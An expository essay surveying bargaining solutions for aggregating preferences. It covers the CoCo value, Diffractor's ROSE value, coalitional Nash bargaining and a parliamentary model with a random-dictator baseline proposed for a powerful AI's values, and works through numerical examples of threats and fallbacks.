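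Another attraction is that nobody gets less than their maximin payoff. A player can always threaten to play the strategy that guarantees this payoff. Their fallback is then at least that high, and the product rule never leaves anyone below their fallback. The player's best threat must therefore give them at least their maximin payoff.

Whether these are good reasons to adopt the rule depends on what it is for. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give axioms for a version with any number of players, and describe the value as an assessment of what each player's position is worth, including the ability to threaten the others. An assessment of strength should include that ability, and may even need to give it more weight, as Esteban and Sákovics (2008) argue in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*. In their example, if two siblings fought over an inheritance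 of 10 euros, they would waste 7 on lawyers and end up with 2 and 1. Nash's rule splits the 7 they would save equally, so they get 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics think the siblings would first agree on the 2 and the 1, then face the same quarrel over the remaining 7, in which the stronger sibling again expects twice as much as the weaker. If this repeats until nothing is left to dispute, they get 6.67 and 3.33. Esteban and Sákovics offer this as an account of which agreements people will reach, whatever the moral merits of those agreements.

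Kalai and Kalai write mainly for an arbitrator who wants a fair and efficient outcome, and they don't claim to describe real negotiations. The designer of an aggregation rule has the arbitrator's role and can decide how much strength should count, and the principals will respond to that decision.

### The device again

In the first section, Bob's device helped him only if the fallback included it. Under the CoCo value, the fallback always includes it, because Bob chooses his threat to maximise his payoff minus Alice's. Alice can only pay, so she has no threat to choose.

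| | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 90 | 90 |
| Bob's largest possible lead over Alice | 40 (own project) | 140 (own project and device) |
| Bob's CoCo value | 45 + 20 = 65 | 45 + 70 = 115 |
| Alice's CoCo value | 45 − 20 = 25 | 45 − 70 = −25 |

These are the splits that Nash's rule gave without and with the device in the fallback, and again Bob never uses it.

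Each further unit of harm still gains Bob half a unit, without limit, and useful work gains him no more. If he improves the shared project so that Alice gets 61 from it instead of 60, the total rises by 1 and his share by 0.5. If both take the same effort, he has no reason to prefer this to making the device 1 unit more painful. Alice would pay up to 50 for a shield that made the device useless, and that money would produce nothing either.

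So the rule fails the test of unconditional harm options about as badly as a rule can. Diffractor uses the Cruciatus curse, the torture spell from Harry Potter, to illustrate the problem. Diffractor went back to the axioms to find which one caused it.

### Do more options ever hurt?

Diffractor's answer is the third condition, that losing an action can't help you. Kalai and Kalai's proof uses this condition twice.

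If we accept the axioms, we can work out the least that Bob can get when he has the device. First, we give Alice a button that produces payoffs of −25 for her and 115 for him, whatever he does. An extra option can't hurt Alice, and the largest total is still 90, so Bob doesn't gain. Next, we remove all of Bob's actions except doing his own project and using the device. Losing options can't help Bob. In the game that remains, either Alice presses the button or the device goes off, and Bob finishes 140 ahead of her in both cases. By the second and fourth conditions, his value must then exceed hers by at least 140. With a total of 90, that gives him at least 115. Neither change to the game raised his value, so he must have been entitled to at least 115 in the original game. The same argument with the roles reversed entitles Alice to at least −25, and the two amounts add up to the full 90.

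The suspicious step is removing Bob's other actions, which improves his bargaining position. If an accident had left him unable to do anything except use the device, Alice would be glad the button existed, since −25 is better than −100. That doesn't mean she should accept −25 when Bob could leave the device off.

Diffractor uses the game of Chicken to show that gaining an option can leave a player worse off. Two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. If both swerve, they get 5 each, and if neither does, they each lose 100. Suppose one car has no steering wheel. Any sensible opponent will swerve, so the driver of that car gets 10. If we install a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve half the time, which reduces the driver's payoff to 5. The CoCo value gives each driver 5 with or without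 the steering wheel, because it lets the opponent bargain by threatening to crash into the car that can't steer.

Giving up the axiom that more options never hurt can give agents a reason to destroy or hide their own options, though. If a driver without a steering wheel gets 10 and a driver with one gets 5, drivers have a reason to remove their steering wheels before the game starts, and if both do it they crash. Diffractor's example avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the driver lacks the steering wheel through no fault of their own, but a rule would have to distinguish that driver from one who removed the wheel deliberately.

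A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* made a related objection based on updateless and functional decision theory. Under these theories, an agent should choose the policy that does best overall, even if it requires an act that looks bad when the time comes. Such an agent can choose the policy of going straight if talks fail. If this makes the other driver give way, the agent does better, which is the only criterion in these theories. The reasoning behind the CoCo value then doesn't depend on an absurd hypothetical, because a driver really could be certain to go straight.

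The objection shows that we can't dismiss Bob's threat just because he would regret carrying it out. But Alice can also choose a policy, such as never paying anyone to leave a device switched off, and against that policy Bob's commitment earns him nothing. The designer of an aggregation rule decides in advance, for everybody, which of two unyielding agents should give way, a question that decision theory alone doesn't settle. A designer who adopts the CoCo value is in effect choosing the yielding policy for Alice.

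### Fallbacks that each side would really want

Diffractor's first repair keeps the equal division of gains but requires the fallback to be a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for themselves given what the other is doing. Diffractor prefers a slightly broader concept, the correlated equilibrium, in which players may also act on a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, provided nobody would gain by ignoring it. Computers can find correlated equilibria quickly, while Nash equilibria are hard to find in general, and an average of two correlated equilibria is always another correlated equilibrium.

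Without the device, the only such fallback for Alice and Bob is Bob's own project, (0, 40), and the split is 25 and 65 as before. If Bob has the device but using it would leave him even slightly worse off, he wouldn't use it in the fallback, so the split doesn't change, as we wanted.

Unfortunately, Bob loses nothing by using the device in the example, so he is indifferent between using it and leaving it off. Either choice is an equilibrium, and so is using the device with any probability in between. Bob's share is 65 if he leaves it off, 115 if he uses it, and 90 if he tosses a coin to decide. Diffractor admits to having no principled way to choose among these equilibria. The choice matters just as much in Chicken. In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the other swerves, in another they do the reverse, and a signal can mix the two in any proportion, so the first driver's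 share can be anything from 0 to 10.

If Bob gets 1 unit of utility from using the device instead of being indifferent, the ambiguity disappears, but the result is worse. The only equilibrium is then for him to use it, so the fallback is (−100, 41). The largest total is still 90, so the gains over the fallback are 149. Bob gets his fallback plus half the gains, or 41 + 74.5 = 115.5.

| Effect on Bob of using the device | Bob's share, CoCo value | Bob's share, equilibrium fallback |
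|---|---|---|
| Costs him 1 | 114.5 | 65 |
| No effect | 115 | anywhere from 65 to 115 |
| He enjoys it by 1 | 115.5 | 115.5 |

A change of 2 units in Bob's feelings moves his share by 1 under the CoCo value and by 50.5 under the repaired rule. Even if he enjoyed the device by only a thousandth of a unit, he would get slightly more than 115. No decision-maker can measure preferences that finely, and Bob could close so small a gap by lying about his feelings or by cultivating a mild taste for cruelty. The commenter who defended unyielding policies also noticed this incentive to change one's preferences before the bargaining starts, but thought it a weak argument because the original scheme doesn't reward honesty either. The commenter is right about the original scheme, but the table shows that under the repaired rule Bob can gain the same amount with a much smaller lie.

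The jump can happen without malice. Suppose Bob likes two of his own projects almost equally, and one of them happens to pollute Alice's well. Which one he would choose in the fallback could depend on the weather, and Alice's payment would change sharply with that choice.

Another suggestion in the comments was to use whatever actually happens when negotiations break down as the fallback. That outcome can be observed only when talks fail, so the commenter proposed assuming that they occasionally do and learning from those failures. But this rule gives Bob a reason to use the device when talks fail, because doing so would establish his reputation for all later negotiations.

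The usual way to divide gains among more than two players is the Shapley value. If players join a group one at a time in random order, each player's Shapley value is the average amount by which their arrival raises what the group can earn. Calculating it requires knowing what each possible group could earn without the others. For the CoCo value, this comes from a zero-sum contest between the group and everyone else over the difference in their total payoffs. For an equilibrium fallback, we'd also have to decide whether the outsiders act as one player or as many, and then choose among the equilibria again.

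### Threats as limits

Both rules subtract the fallback from everyone's payoff before dividing what remains, so every change in the fallback moves the split. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, study bargaining among several people in which groups, as well as individuals, can walk away. Their solution uses the threats of groups only to rule out agreements that a group could improve on for all its members by leaving. Among the remaining agreements, it picks the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their individual disagreement payoffs. A group's threat therefore affects the outcome only if the group would otherwise have gained by carrying it out.

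In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, three people can produce 1 together, the first two can produce 0.8 without the third, and no other group can produce anything. A solution that treats the pair's 0.8 as a fallback gives the first two 0.45 each and the third 0.1. In Ray and Vohra's solution, the pair can credibly threaten to leave and split its 0.8 equally, for 0.4 each. An equal three-way division would fail because both would leave. But neither can leave without the other, so giving one of them 0.4 is enough to keep the pair from leaving. The other two people then get 0.3 each.

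They derive this treatment from what they call an expansion axiom. Suppose that only two agreements are available, no group would walk out on either, and the rule permits the first. The axiom requires that the rule still permit the first after some scaling up of each person's payoffs, with the same factors used in both agreements and the threats left unchanged. A rule that subtracts group threats can violate this. If the agreements are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and a threat of 1 is subtracted from each of the first two people's payoffs, the products are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the agreements tie. Doubling all the payoffs changes the products to 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the first agreement loses. It also loses under every other enlargement.

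For threats by individuals, Ray and Vohra leave open whether a person gets the same while talks are stalled as by leaving for good. They cite Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who argued from experiments and theory that an outside option should matter only if it is better than the deal on offer, since otherwise nobody would believe a threat to take it.

We can apply this to Alice and Bob by assuming that Bob does neither project while they are talking, which is worth 0 to both. His own project is then an outside option worth 40. An equal split of the 90 gives each of them 45, which is more than 40, so the option has no effect and Bob gets 45 instead of 65. If his own project were worth 60 to him, he would get 60 and Alice would get 30.

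The device makes no difference here, because it doesn't raise what Bob gets by leaving. Ray and Vohra define a threat as only the payoff that a group can secure for itself, with no implication for anybody else. The split also stays the same if Bob enjoys using the device by 1 unit, because leaving then gives him 41, which is still less than 45. But suppose that Bob can use the device while the talks drag on, and that Alice can't escape it by leaving. The disagreement point then includes the harm and becomes (−100, 0), so the rule gives Bob 95 and Alice −5. How much Bob gains from the device depends on whether the designer counts it as part of the stalemate or as something that happens afterwards.

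Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the theory to cases in which a group's prospects after leaving depend on what the others do, and they assume that the separate groups then each pursue their own interests. They also draw from the theory what they call a "pragmatic ethic", which is to move as close to equal payoffs as possible without driving any group away. Bob may not think this fair, since he is the one who gives up a project he values. An agent can still gain by ruining somebody's alternatives. If Alice had an offer elsewhere worth 48, she would get 48 and Bob 42. A device that spoiled that offer would return them to 45 each, a gain of 3 for Bob. But he can't use the device to push her below the equal split as long as the stalemate itself stays harmless.

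## The ROSE value: paying for cooperation but not for harm

Under the CoCo value, Bob earns money from a device he would never use. Under an even split from an equilibrium fallback, he earns money if he gets any pleasure at all from using the device. Diffractor's next proposal, the ROSE value, avoids both results by paying Bob only for what he gives up when he cooperates. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The random order matters only when several players can act, so the simplest example is Alice and Bob, where Alice can only pay.

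### When only one side can act

If Alice offered nothing, Bob would do his own project and get 40. The shared project gives him 30 and Alice 60, so she offers him 10 to switch (and perhaps a cent more, to break the tie). Bob ends up with 40 and Alice with 50. In general,

Bob's payoff = max u2,

Alice's payoff = max (u1 + u2) − max u2,

where each maximum is over everything Bob can do.

Using the device doesn't raise Bob's best payoff above 40, and every outcome in which he uses it has a total below the maximum of 90. So Alice gets 50 and Bob gets 40 with or without it. If he gets 1 unit of enjoyment from using it, his best payoff is 41, and the split becomes 49 for Alice and 41 for Bob. He got 115.5 with the same enjoyment under both earlier rules.

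Bob still profits from hostile preferences. If using the device gave him 60 units of pleasure, he would get 100 and Alice would get −10. The rule compensates him in full for the pleasure he gives up, and it would give the same compensation to a selfish Bob who pretended to be that cruel. The rule also doesn't account for rights. If Bob's favourite option were to steal something from Alice that he could sell for 40, she would have to pay him 40 not to.

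### Why this division and no other

Diffractor proves that in this one-sided case, only one division meets all of the following conditions:

1. Nobody gets less than their maximin payoff.
2. The two don't settle for an outcome if another is better for both.
3. Giving Bob an option that only duplicates what he can already do changes nothing.
4. Gaining options never hurts Bob.
5. Giving Bob buttons that destroy utility at no cost to himself, and that work whatever else happens, changes nothing.

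The proof starts with a simpler game and changes it step by step into the real one. The steps below use the numbers from the example.

1. Bob can either press a button that gives Alice 50 and himself 40, or do the shared project, which gives 60 and 30. Alice can't end up below 50 without paying, and Bob can secure 40. The largest total is 90, so the only division that respects both guarantees is 50 and 40.
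2. Bob acquires the means to destroy any amount of Alice's utility or his own. By the fifth condition, the division stays the same.
3. Bob gets back the rest of his original options, such as his own project and the device. He could already have produced the same results by pressing the button and then destroying some utility. (His own project, for instance, is the button minus 50 for Alice.) By the third condition, the division still stays the same.
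4. Bob loses the button and the means of destruction. Losing options can't help him, so he gets at most 40. He can still secure 40 with his own project, so he gets exactly 40, and efficiency gives Alice the other 50. The game is now the original one.

The CoCo value also meets the first four conditions, so a designer who accepts them has to choose between the CoCo and ROSE values by deciding whether Bob's power to destroy should count. An even split that uses Bob's favourite option as the fallback fails the fourth condition. Suppose Bob found a better version of his own project, worth 41 to him and 30 to Alice. His share would drop from 65 to 50.5 because Alice's fallback would rise by 30, so he would do better to ignore the new version. Under the ROSE value, he would get 41.

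Diffractor blamed the fourth condition for the CoCo value's weakness to threats. Here it applies only to Bob, but the CoCo argument also required it for Alice, who was given an extra button there.

### The baker's bread

Under the ROSE value, Alice keeps the whole gain from the shared project, and one commenter thought this unfair to people who have already done their work. For example, a baker has made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Since he has no other use for it, under the ROSE value she pays him one cent, which is too little for any baker to stay in business.

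The same commenter suggested that the baker phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, his best alternative is now to bake nothing and keep his dollar, so she has to promise him $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want bread, she could promise $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 if she does. The rule then gives the right incentive, because he bakes exactly when she values the bread at more than it costs.

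This reply works if the two can make binding agreements early enough and the rule covers the whole sequence of events, not just the remaining decisions. An AI system that applied the rule afresh each time a user asked for something would treat all past effort as sunk. Even when the agreement comes first, the baker only covers his costs, including his labour, and gets no part of the gain from trade.

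### When both sides can act

What Bob likes best will usually depend on what Alice does, and the reverse. To break the circle, Diffractor has one of them go first. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy and Bob simply replies with whatever is best for him. She can then pay him just enough to choose the reply with the largest total instead, and keep the rest. The most she can make in this way is her extractable surplus:

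s1 = the maximum, over Alice's strategies, of [max (u1 + u2) − max u2],

where the two inner maxima are over Bob's replies. Bob's extractable surplus, s2, is the same with the roles reversed. Strategies may be random, in which case the player who replies knows the odds but not the result.

The player who goes second then makes a counteroffer. If S is the largest total available, Bob can promise Alice her s1, ask her to help bring about S, and keep S − s1 for himself. A coin toss decides who goes first, so on average

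Alice's payoff = ½ S + ½ (s1 − s2),

and Bob gets the rest. This is the CoCo formula with each side's extractable surplus in place of its lead over the other.

If the first of the two hot-dog sellers commits to the beach, the second would earn 100 by following and only 80 at the airport. The first can pay it 20 to go to the airport, keeping 80 of the 100 that it earns alone at the beach. The second seller then proposes a better arrangement, in which it has the beach to itself and the total is 240. It gives the first seller 80 and keeps 160. If the second seller commits to the beach first, the first would earn 50 there and 40 at the airport, so a payment of 10 keeps it away. That leaves the first seller with 50 and the second with 190. Averaged over the two cases, the first seller gets 65 and the second gets 175.

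The CoCo value gave the two sellers 95 and 145. The first seller does worse under the ROSE value because its presence at the beach costs the second seller far more than it earns the first. Under the CoCo value, that difference gave the first seller power, even though it came from ordinary competition. The ROSE value discounts it just as it discounts a weapon.

Bob gains nothing from a device that works unconditionally. If he goes first and commits to using it, the total and the most that Alice could get without his payment both fall by 100, so his surplus, which is the difference between them, stays the same. If Alice goes first, Bob replies with whatever he likes best, and using the device gives him nothing he values.

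The rule also handles Chicken as Diffractor wanted, giving 10 instead of 5 to a driver who has no steering wheel, but this gives drivers a reason to remove their steering wheels beforehand. Diffractor proves that the player who goes first never regrets having more options, but this guarantee does not extend to the average.

The same numbers also follow from a fallback. Suppose each seller in the hot-dog game insists that going first is fair, and refuses to let the other have more than the other would get in that case. The first seller then gets 50 and the second gets 160, which leaves 30 unclaimed. Splitting the 30 evenly gives them 65 and 175. Diffractor takes this as a sign that the rule fits with a known way of dealing with people who have different ideas of fairness, which is to refuse unfair offers just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them.

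The story about going first is harder to accept as an account of what independent agents would do. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni objects to explaining bargaining by supposing that an agent reasons as if it moved first "in logical time", unless one also says why the agent would expect this to turn out well. In DiGiovanni's analysis, Alice may program her agent to demand more from anyone who looks at her demands before choosing their own. Bob then has a reason not to look, and both may commit blindly to incompatible demands. Neither would volunteer to be the player who simply replies. A joint decision-maker can assign the roles by lot and impose the result, so the objection weakens the ROSE value less as an aggregation rule than as a prediction about independent agents.

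### A bomb in the group house

Diffractor found that the obvious way to extend the rule to more players can give a player less than their maximin payoff. This method treats each group and everyone outside it as two big players, finds each group's ROSE value, and splits the total among the players using the Shapley value.

The counterexample is a group house containing a bomb that will explode unless someone puts in a dollar. We treat the bomb as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Two housemates each get 10 if the house survives and 0 otherwise. The best total is 19, and the bomb can secure 0 by exploding, so the housemates have to pay it 1.

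The bomb's Shapley value is the average change in a group's value when the bomb joins, taken over every joining order. If it joins first or last, it changes nothing. If it joins second, between the two housemates, the group's value falls from 10 to 9 because the burden of keeping the bomb quiet shifts from the outsiders to the group. The average is therefore −1/3. With ten housemates it would be about −0.82, because the bomb would usually join somewhere in the middle. In either case, the bomb does better by exploding.

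Diffractor fixes this by drawing a random order for all the players at once, instead of first sorting them into two teams, and letting each player extract surplus from the ones who come later. With three players, the last one would do what is best for itself. The middle player foresees this and works out what it could gain by paying the last player to do something else. The first player foresees both and works out what it would gain by paying the middle player to join forces. The later players then make counteroffers in turn, each promising the earlier players what they could have secured and claiming whatever its own cooperation adds. The ROSE value is the average over all orders.

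In the group house, the bomb gets 0 in every order. The order determines which housemate gets 10 and which gets 9, so each gets 9.5 on average, in effect splitting the cost of the dollar.

*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) uses random orders for a similar purpose. In its "price, accept and choose" procedure, each player gets exactly what they add to the group of players who move after them, provided everyone plays their best strategy at every stage. Some positions are better than others, so the order is drawn at random beforehand, which makes the expected payoffs equal to the Shapley value. The ROSE value does not yet have a comparable result about what self-interested players would do in a specific procedure, and Diffractor lists deriving the value from more basic assumptions about agents as an open problem.

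### What is proved

Diffractor proves that, for any number of players who can pay one another, the ROSE values add up to the largest available total and nobody gets less than their maximin payoff. Giving the players buttons that destroy one another's utility changes nobody's value, no matter how unequal the buttons are in strength. Two players in identical positions get the same value. A player who can't do anything and always gets a payoff of 0 has a value of 0 and doesn't affect the other players' values. If everyone's payoffs change by a small amount, the values change by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, although the multiple seems to grow exponentially with the number of players.

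The ROSE value also provably gives no player more than the most they could get from the game itself, before any payments. Diffractor found this odd because it implies that, much like the baker, a player with nothing to gain or lose in the game would get no reward for doing everyone else an enormous favour.

The same property has so far prevented a proof that a ROSE equilibrium exists in every game where players can't pay one another. To define this equilibrium, Diffractor takes an efficient outcome, finds the weights under which it maximises the weighted sum of utilities, and treats the weights as exchange rates for an imaginary currency. The outcome is a ROSE equilibrium if the ROSE values in this currency lead back to it. Diffractor proved a general theorem about when such outcomes exist, but it requires, among other conditions, that players still earn something for helping others when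 their own weight has shrunk to zero. Under the ROSE value they earn only the minimum that makes helping worthwhile, which shrinks to zero too. Diffractor hopes to salvage the proof.

Uniqueness is also unsettled outside the one-sided case. Diffractor later adapted the proof to two players who can both act, but wasn't satisfied with it because some of the axioms it needs are less obvious. The ROSE value also has no version for players with private information, whereas the CoCo value does. Diffractor asks for an efficient way to compute the value for a given order, since one could then estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

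### Conditional threats

The protection against Bob's device relies on the harm being the same whatever Alice does. Suppose instead that Alice can choose between X, which gives her 50 and Bob 0, and Y, which gives her 0 and Bob 20. Bob can't do anything, so the ROSE value is 50 for Alice and 0 for Bob.

Now Bob acquires a move that lowers Alice's payoff by 60 if she picks X and doesn't affect it if she picks Y. If Alice goes first, she commits to X and gets 50, because Bob gains nothing by making his move. If Bob goes first, he commits to the move, and Alice's best reply would be Y, which would give him 20. She offers him that 20 not to make the move, picks X, and keeps 30. On average, Alice gets 40 and Bob gets 10.

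So threats of this kind do pay, but only up to a point:

| Cost to Alice if she picks X | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| No such move | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| 20 | 50, 0 | 40, 10 |
| 40 | 45, 5 | 30, 20 |
| 60 | 40, 10 | 20, 30 |
| 1000 | 40, 10 | 15, 35 |

If the harm is 20, Bob gains nothing under the ROSE value, because X is still better for Alice and still has the larger total. Once the harm reaches 50, he gains half of the 20 that her compliance is worth to him, and increasing the harm further does not increase his gain.

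A rule that ignores all conditional harm may be wrong. One commenter on Diffractor's proposal imagined a thief who could break into a house and steal the owner's gold. The owner can defend the gold, which would make the theft much worse for the thief but harm nobody who stays away. This defense is also conditional harm, so a rule that ignored it would treat the gold as undefended.

A more serious weakness appears when Bob can make his actions depend on payments. In Diffractor's definition, the players use payments to carry out the division, but payments are not moves in the game. Diffractor proves that making plain payments into moves changes nothing, but Bob might also be able to commit to a policy that reacts to them. In the original example, he could commit to doing the shared project if Alice pays a price he names, and otherwise doing his own project and using the device on her. If he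 goes first, he can name a price of 160, since Alice ends up at −100 whether she pays or refuses, and he gets 190. If she goes first, she offers him 10, and the payoffs are 50 for Alice and 40 for Bob, as before. The averages are −25 for Alice and 115 for Bob, which equal the CoCo value.

The baker's income depends on the same modelling decision. If he can only hand over the bread or throw it away, he gets a cent. If he and Alice can each name a price and refuse to trade at any other, each could extract the whole value of the bread by going first, so they split it evenly. Diffractor notes that the ROSE value agrees with the older rules in this kind of bargaining. For example, a widget worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other sells for $9. A designer who wants to give honest sellers a share of the gain has to let them refuse to sell without payment. If the rule then treats a threat to do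 harm unless paid the same way as that refusal, it will also pay Bob for his device.

### Bargaining without money

Suppose Alice and Bob can't pay each other and have to agree on one of three options. Alice's favourite gives her 10 and Bob 0, written (10, 0). Bob's favourite is (0, 10), and the third option is a compromise, (8, 8). They may also agree on a lottery between options. If they don't agree, both get 0.

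Applied to such a problem, Diffractor's method picks out what are called ROSE points. Let M1 be the most that Alice could get from any agreement that doesn't leave Bob below his fallback, and M2 the most that Bob could get without leaving Alice below hers. Here both are 10. An efficient agreement (u1, u2) maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights a1 and a2. It is a ROSE point if

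a1 (M1 − u1) = a2 (M2 − u2),

so that at the exchange rate given by the weights, the two have come down equally far from the most they could have hoped for. Nash's solution meets the opposite condition, under which they have climbed equally far from the fallback.

The compromise is a ROSE point, since at equal weights both have given up 2, but there are two others. Along the line from Bob's favourite to the compromise, Alice gains 4 units for each unit Bob loses, so a unit of his utility has four times the weight of hers. At (5, 8.75), a lottery between these two options, Alice has given up 5 and Bob 1.25. These losses are equal once weighted, so this is a ROSE point, and by symmetry so is (8.75, 5). The method has a minor weakness in that it permits such lopsided agreements in a symmetric problem with a good compromise.

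In return, the fallback matters much less. Suppose Bob can arrange for Alice to get −100 if talks fail, while he still gets 0. Nash's rule then selects Bob's favourite instead of the compromise, which leaves Alice with nothing. No available agreement was worse for Alice than her old fallback, so M2 is still 10 and the three ROSE points don't move. Diffractor gives the example of people who settle on a good agreement and then learn that sharks will eat them if they disagree, and advises them to keep the same agreement.

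A fallback does matter if it limits what the other side could ask for. If Bob could get 5 by walking away, Alice's limit, the most she could hope for, would drop from 10 to 8.75, and her best ROSE point would drop from 8.75 to 8.125. That seems right, since Bob really does have an alternative. But harmful fallbacks can work in the same way when the possible agreements include very bad ones. In the first section's division of 100, Bob lowers Alice's fallback to −40. If they can only agree on how to divide the 100, the ROSE point stays at 50 each. If an agreement can also take money out of Alice's savings, Bob's limit rises from 100 to 140, and the ROSE point moves to 30 for Alice and 70 for Bob, as under Nash's rule.

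Every ROSE point is at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome within the limits set by the other's fallback. The condition above means that a straight line touches the set of possible agreements at the ROSE point, and that this point is midway between where the line reaches Alice's limit and where it reaches Bob's. No agreement lies beyond the line, so at Alice's limit the line gives Bob at least as much as her favourite outcome would, and at Bob's limit it gives Alice at least as much as his favourite would. The midpoint is therefore at least as good for both as the average of the two favourites. In the example that average is (5, 5), and Alice's worst ROSE point gives her exactly 5. Nash's rule does not guarantee her this much, and it left her with 0 once Bob had changed the fallback.

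Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, made the coin toss itself the consequence of failure. If two people can't agree, chance picks one of them to choose the outcome. Soileau added the restriction that the chosen person may not pick an outcome if another is equally good for them and better for the other person, so someone who doesn't care about hurting the other can't do it anyway. Diffractor instead uses the coin toss as a rule of thumb for checking a proposed deal, and notes that it gives people no reason to lie about which outcome they like best. (It is much less reassuring as a guarantee if one side's favourite outcome is a catastrophe for the other, since a fair coin still gives it an even chance.)

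Alice and Bob still have three ROSE points and no rule for choosing among them. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which one to pick, with each side now guaranteed the payoff from its worst ROSE point. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* had proposed something similar for choosing among fallbacks, and Harsanyi had the idea long before for a related solution. In the example, the new fallback is (5, 5), which lowers both limits to 8.75, and each side's worst ROSE point now gives it 6.875 instead of 5. Another round raises this to about 7.6, and further rounds bring it as close to 8 as they like. Diffractor hasn't proved that this happens in general, or worked out what the rounds would look like with more than two people.

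Another commenter worried that one stubborn player could carry the threats into the later rounds. Diffractor answered that if a round fails, the players still get the guarantee from the round before. Diffractor also said that players can't stop somebody from being a jerk but can act so that the jerk doesn't gain from it. The first point assumes that everyone honours the earlier guarantees, which a joint decision-maker could enforce more easily than the players could.

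### Attempts to go further

Diffractor most wanted to fix the ROSE value's vulnerability to conditional threats. In a comment after publishing the ROSE value, Diffractor announced a candidate that seemed to resist them, then found that it didn't, and later reported a second candidate that provably did. The second was also less contrived, but much work remained, and the comment didn't give the construction. Diffractor's later posts, mainly about updateless decision theory and a method of robust optimisation, don't describe it either.

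*Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) sketches two variants without working out the results of either. One averages over sequences in which the same player can move several times, but leaves open how much weight each sequence should get. In the other, only a fraction α of each payment arrives. To give Bob the 10 he needs, Alice would then have to send 10/α. If half of every payment were lost, she would send 20 and end up with 40 instead of 50. If less than a sixth arrived, it would no longer be worth paying him.

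## A parliament of delegates with a random-dictator baseline

When two people can't agree, Soileau would let chance pick one of them to decide. Writers on AI have extended this lottery to everyone alive. In their version, the random-dictator lottery, used earlier only to set the units for a weighted sum, becomes the disagreement point.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

This use of the lottery comes from a debate about what a very powerful AI system should do for humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition in Yudkowsky's sense is to have box B. Extrapolation also covers conflicts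 within a person. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred he hopes to outgrow, and would be horrified by the killing once he had outgrown it, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting rules. He imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building such an AI. Telling him to implement the Qur'an wouldn't work, because he would refuse. They need advice that he would also want them to follow, and Yudkowsky thinks both sides would tell each other to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. Each side can accept this procedure while expecting it to vindicate its own views.

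Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a 2016 encyclopedia entry, compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on how to measure it. In the comments, a reader doubted that giving everyone alive equal weight would prevent a fight, since almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved would lose influence.

The procedure still needs a way to handle wishes that conflict after extrapolation. Yudkowsky thought a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might have to give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. But he gave no formula, and later in the same essay he stopped treating these principles as part of the starting rules, because he worried they would make the programmers' first choices too hard to correct. Arbital's entry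 points to a more definite method, which philosophers invented for a different problem.

### Votes that the delegates expect a lottery to settle

In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) asked how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. He imagined a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might then live mostly selfishly but donate part of their income, since the utilitarian delegates would concede almost everything else to secure the donations.

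In an ordinary vote, 51 delegates out of 100 can ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that if the 51 falsely believe 49 votes carry a 49% chance of winning, they have a reason to offer the minority something. Suppose one side's favourite is A, the other's is B, and both consider C 99% as good as their favourite. Both sides prefer C to an even chance of A or B, so everyone votes for C. Because no lottery actually takes place, an option that almost nobody supports can't win by luck.

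Newberry and Ord distinguish their procedure from a random dictatorship because the delegates can make deals before they vote. But a delegate who gets no deal will vote for its own favourite, so everyone expects a random dictatorship if bargaining fails. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion from 2014, one participant called this lottery a fairly natural disagreement point, and others discussed using it as the starting point for Nash's rule. The researcher Wei Dai had described a more literal version. Each person gets an AI with that person's utility function, and on a fixed date a lottery picks one of these AIs to take over the universe. Until then the AIs negotiate, with help to enforce their agreements. If they all agree, it no longer matters which one wins the lottery.

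Arbital applies Bostrom's model to people instead of theories. For example, a vegan minority wouldn't have to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because it could use its bargaining power on that issue, and hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting animals. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the parliamentary approach so underspecified that it is largely unclear how such a parliament would behave.

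### Delegates who threaten

Yudkowsky saw early on that the delegates should not negotiate exactly like real agents, who might threaten to adopt an extremely negative policy to gain leverage. For example, a delegate who wants more land could announce that, if chosen, it will ruin everyone who voted against giving it the land. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't use blackmail, but he admitted in a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* that he did not have a full specification of that rule.

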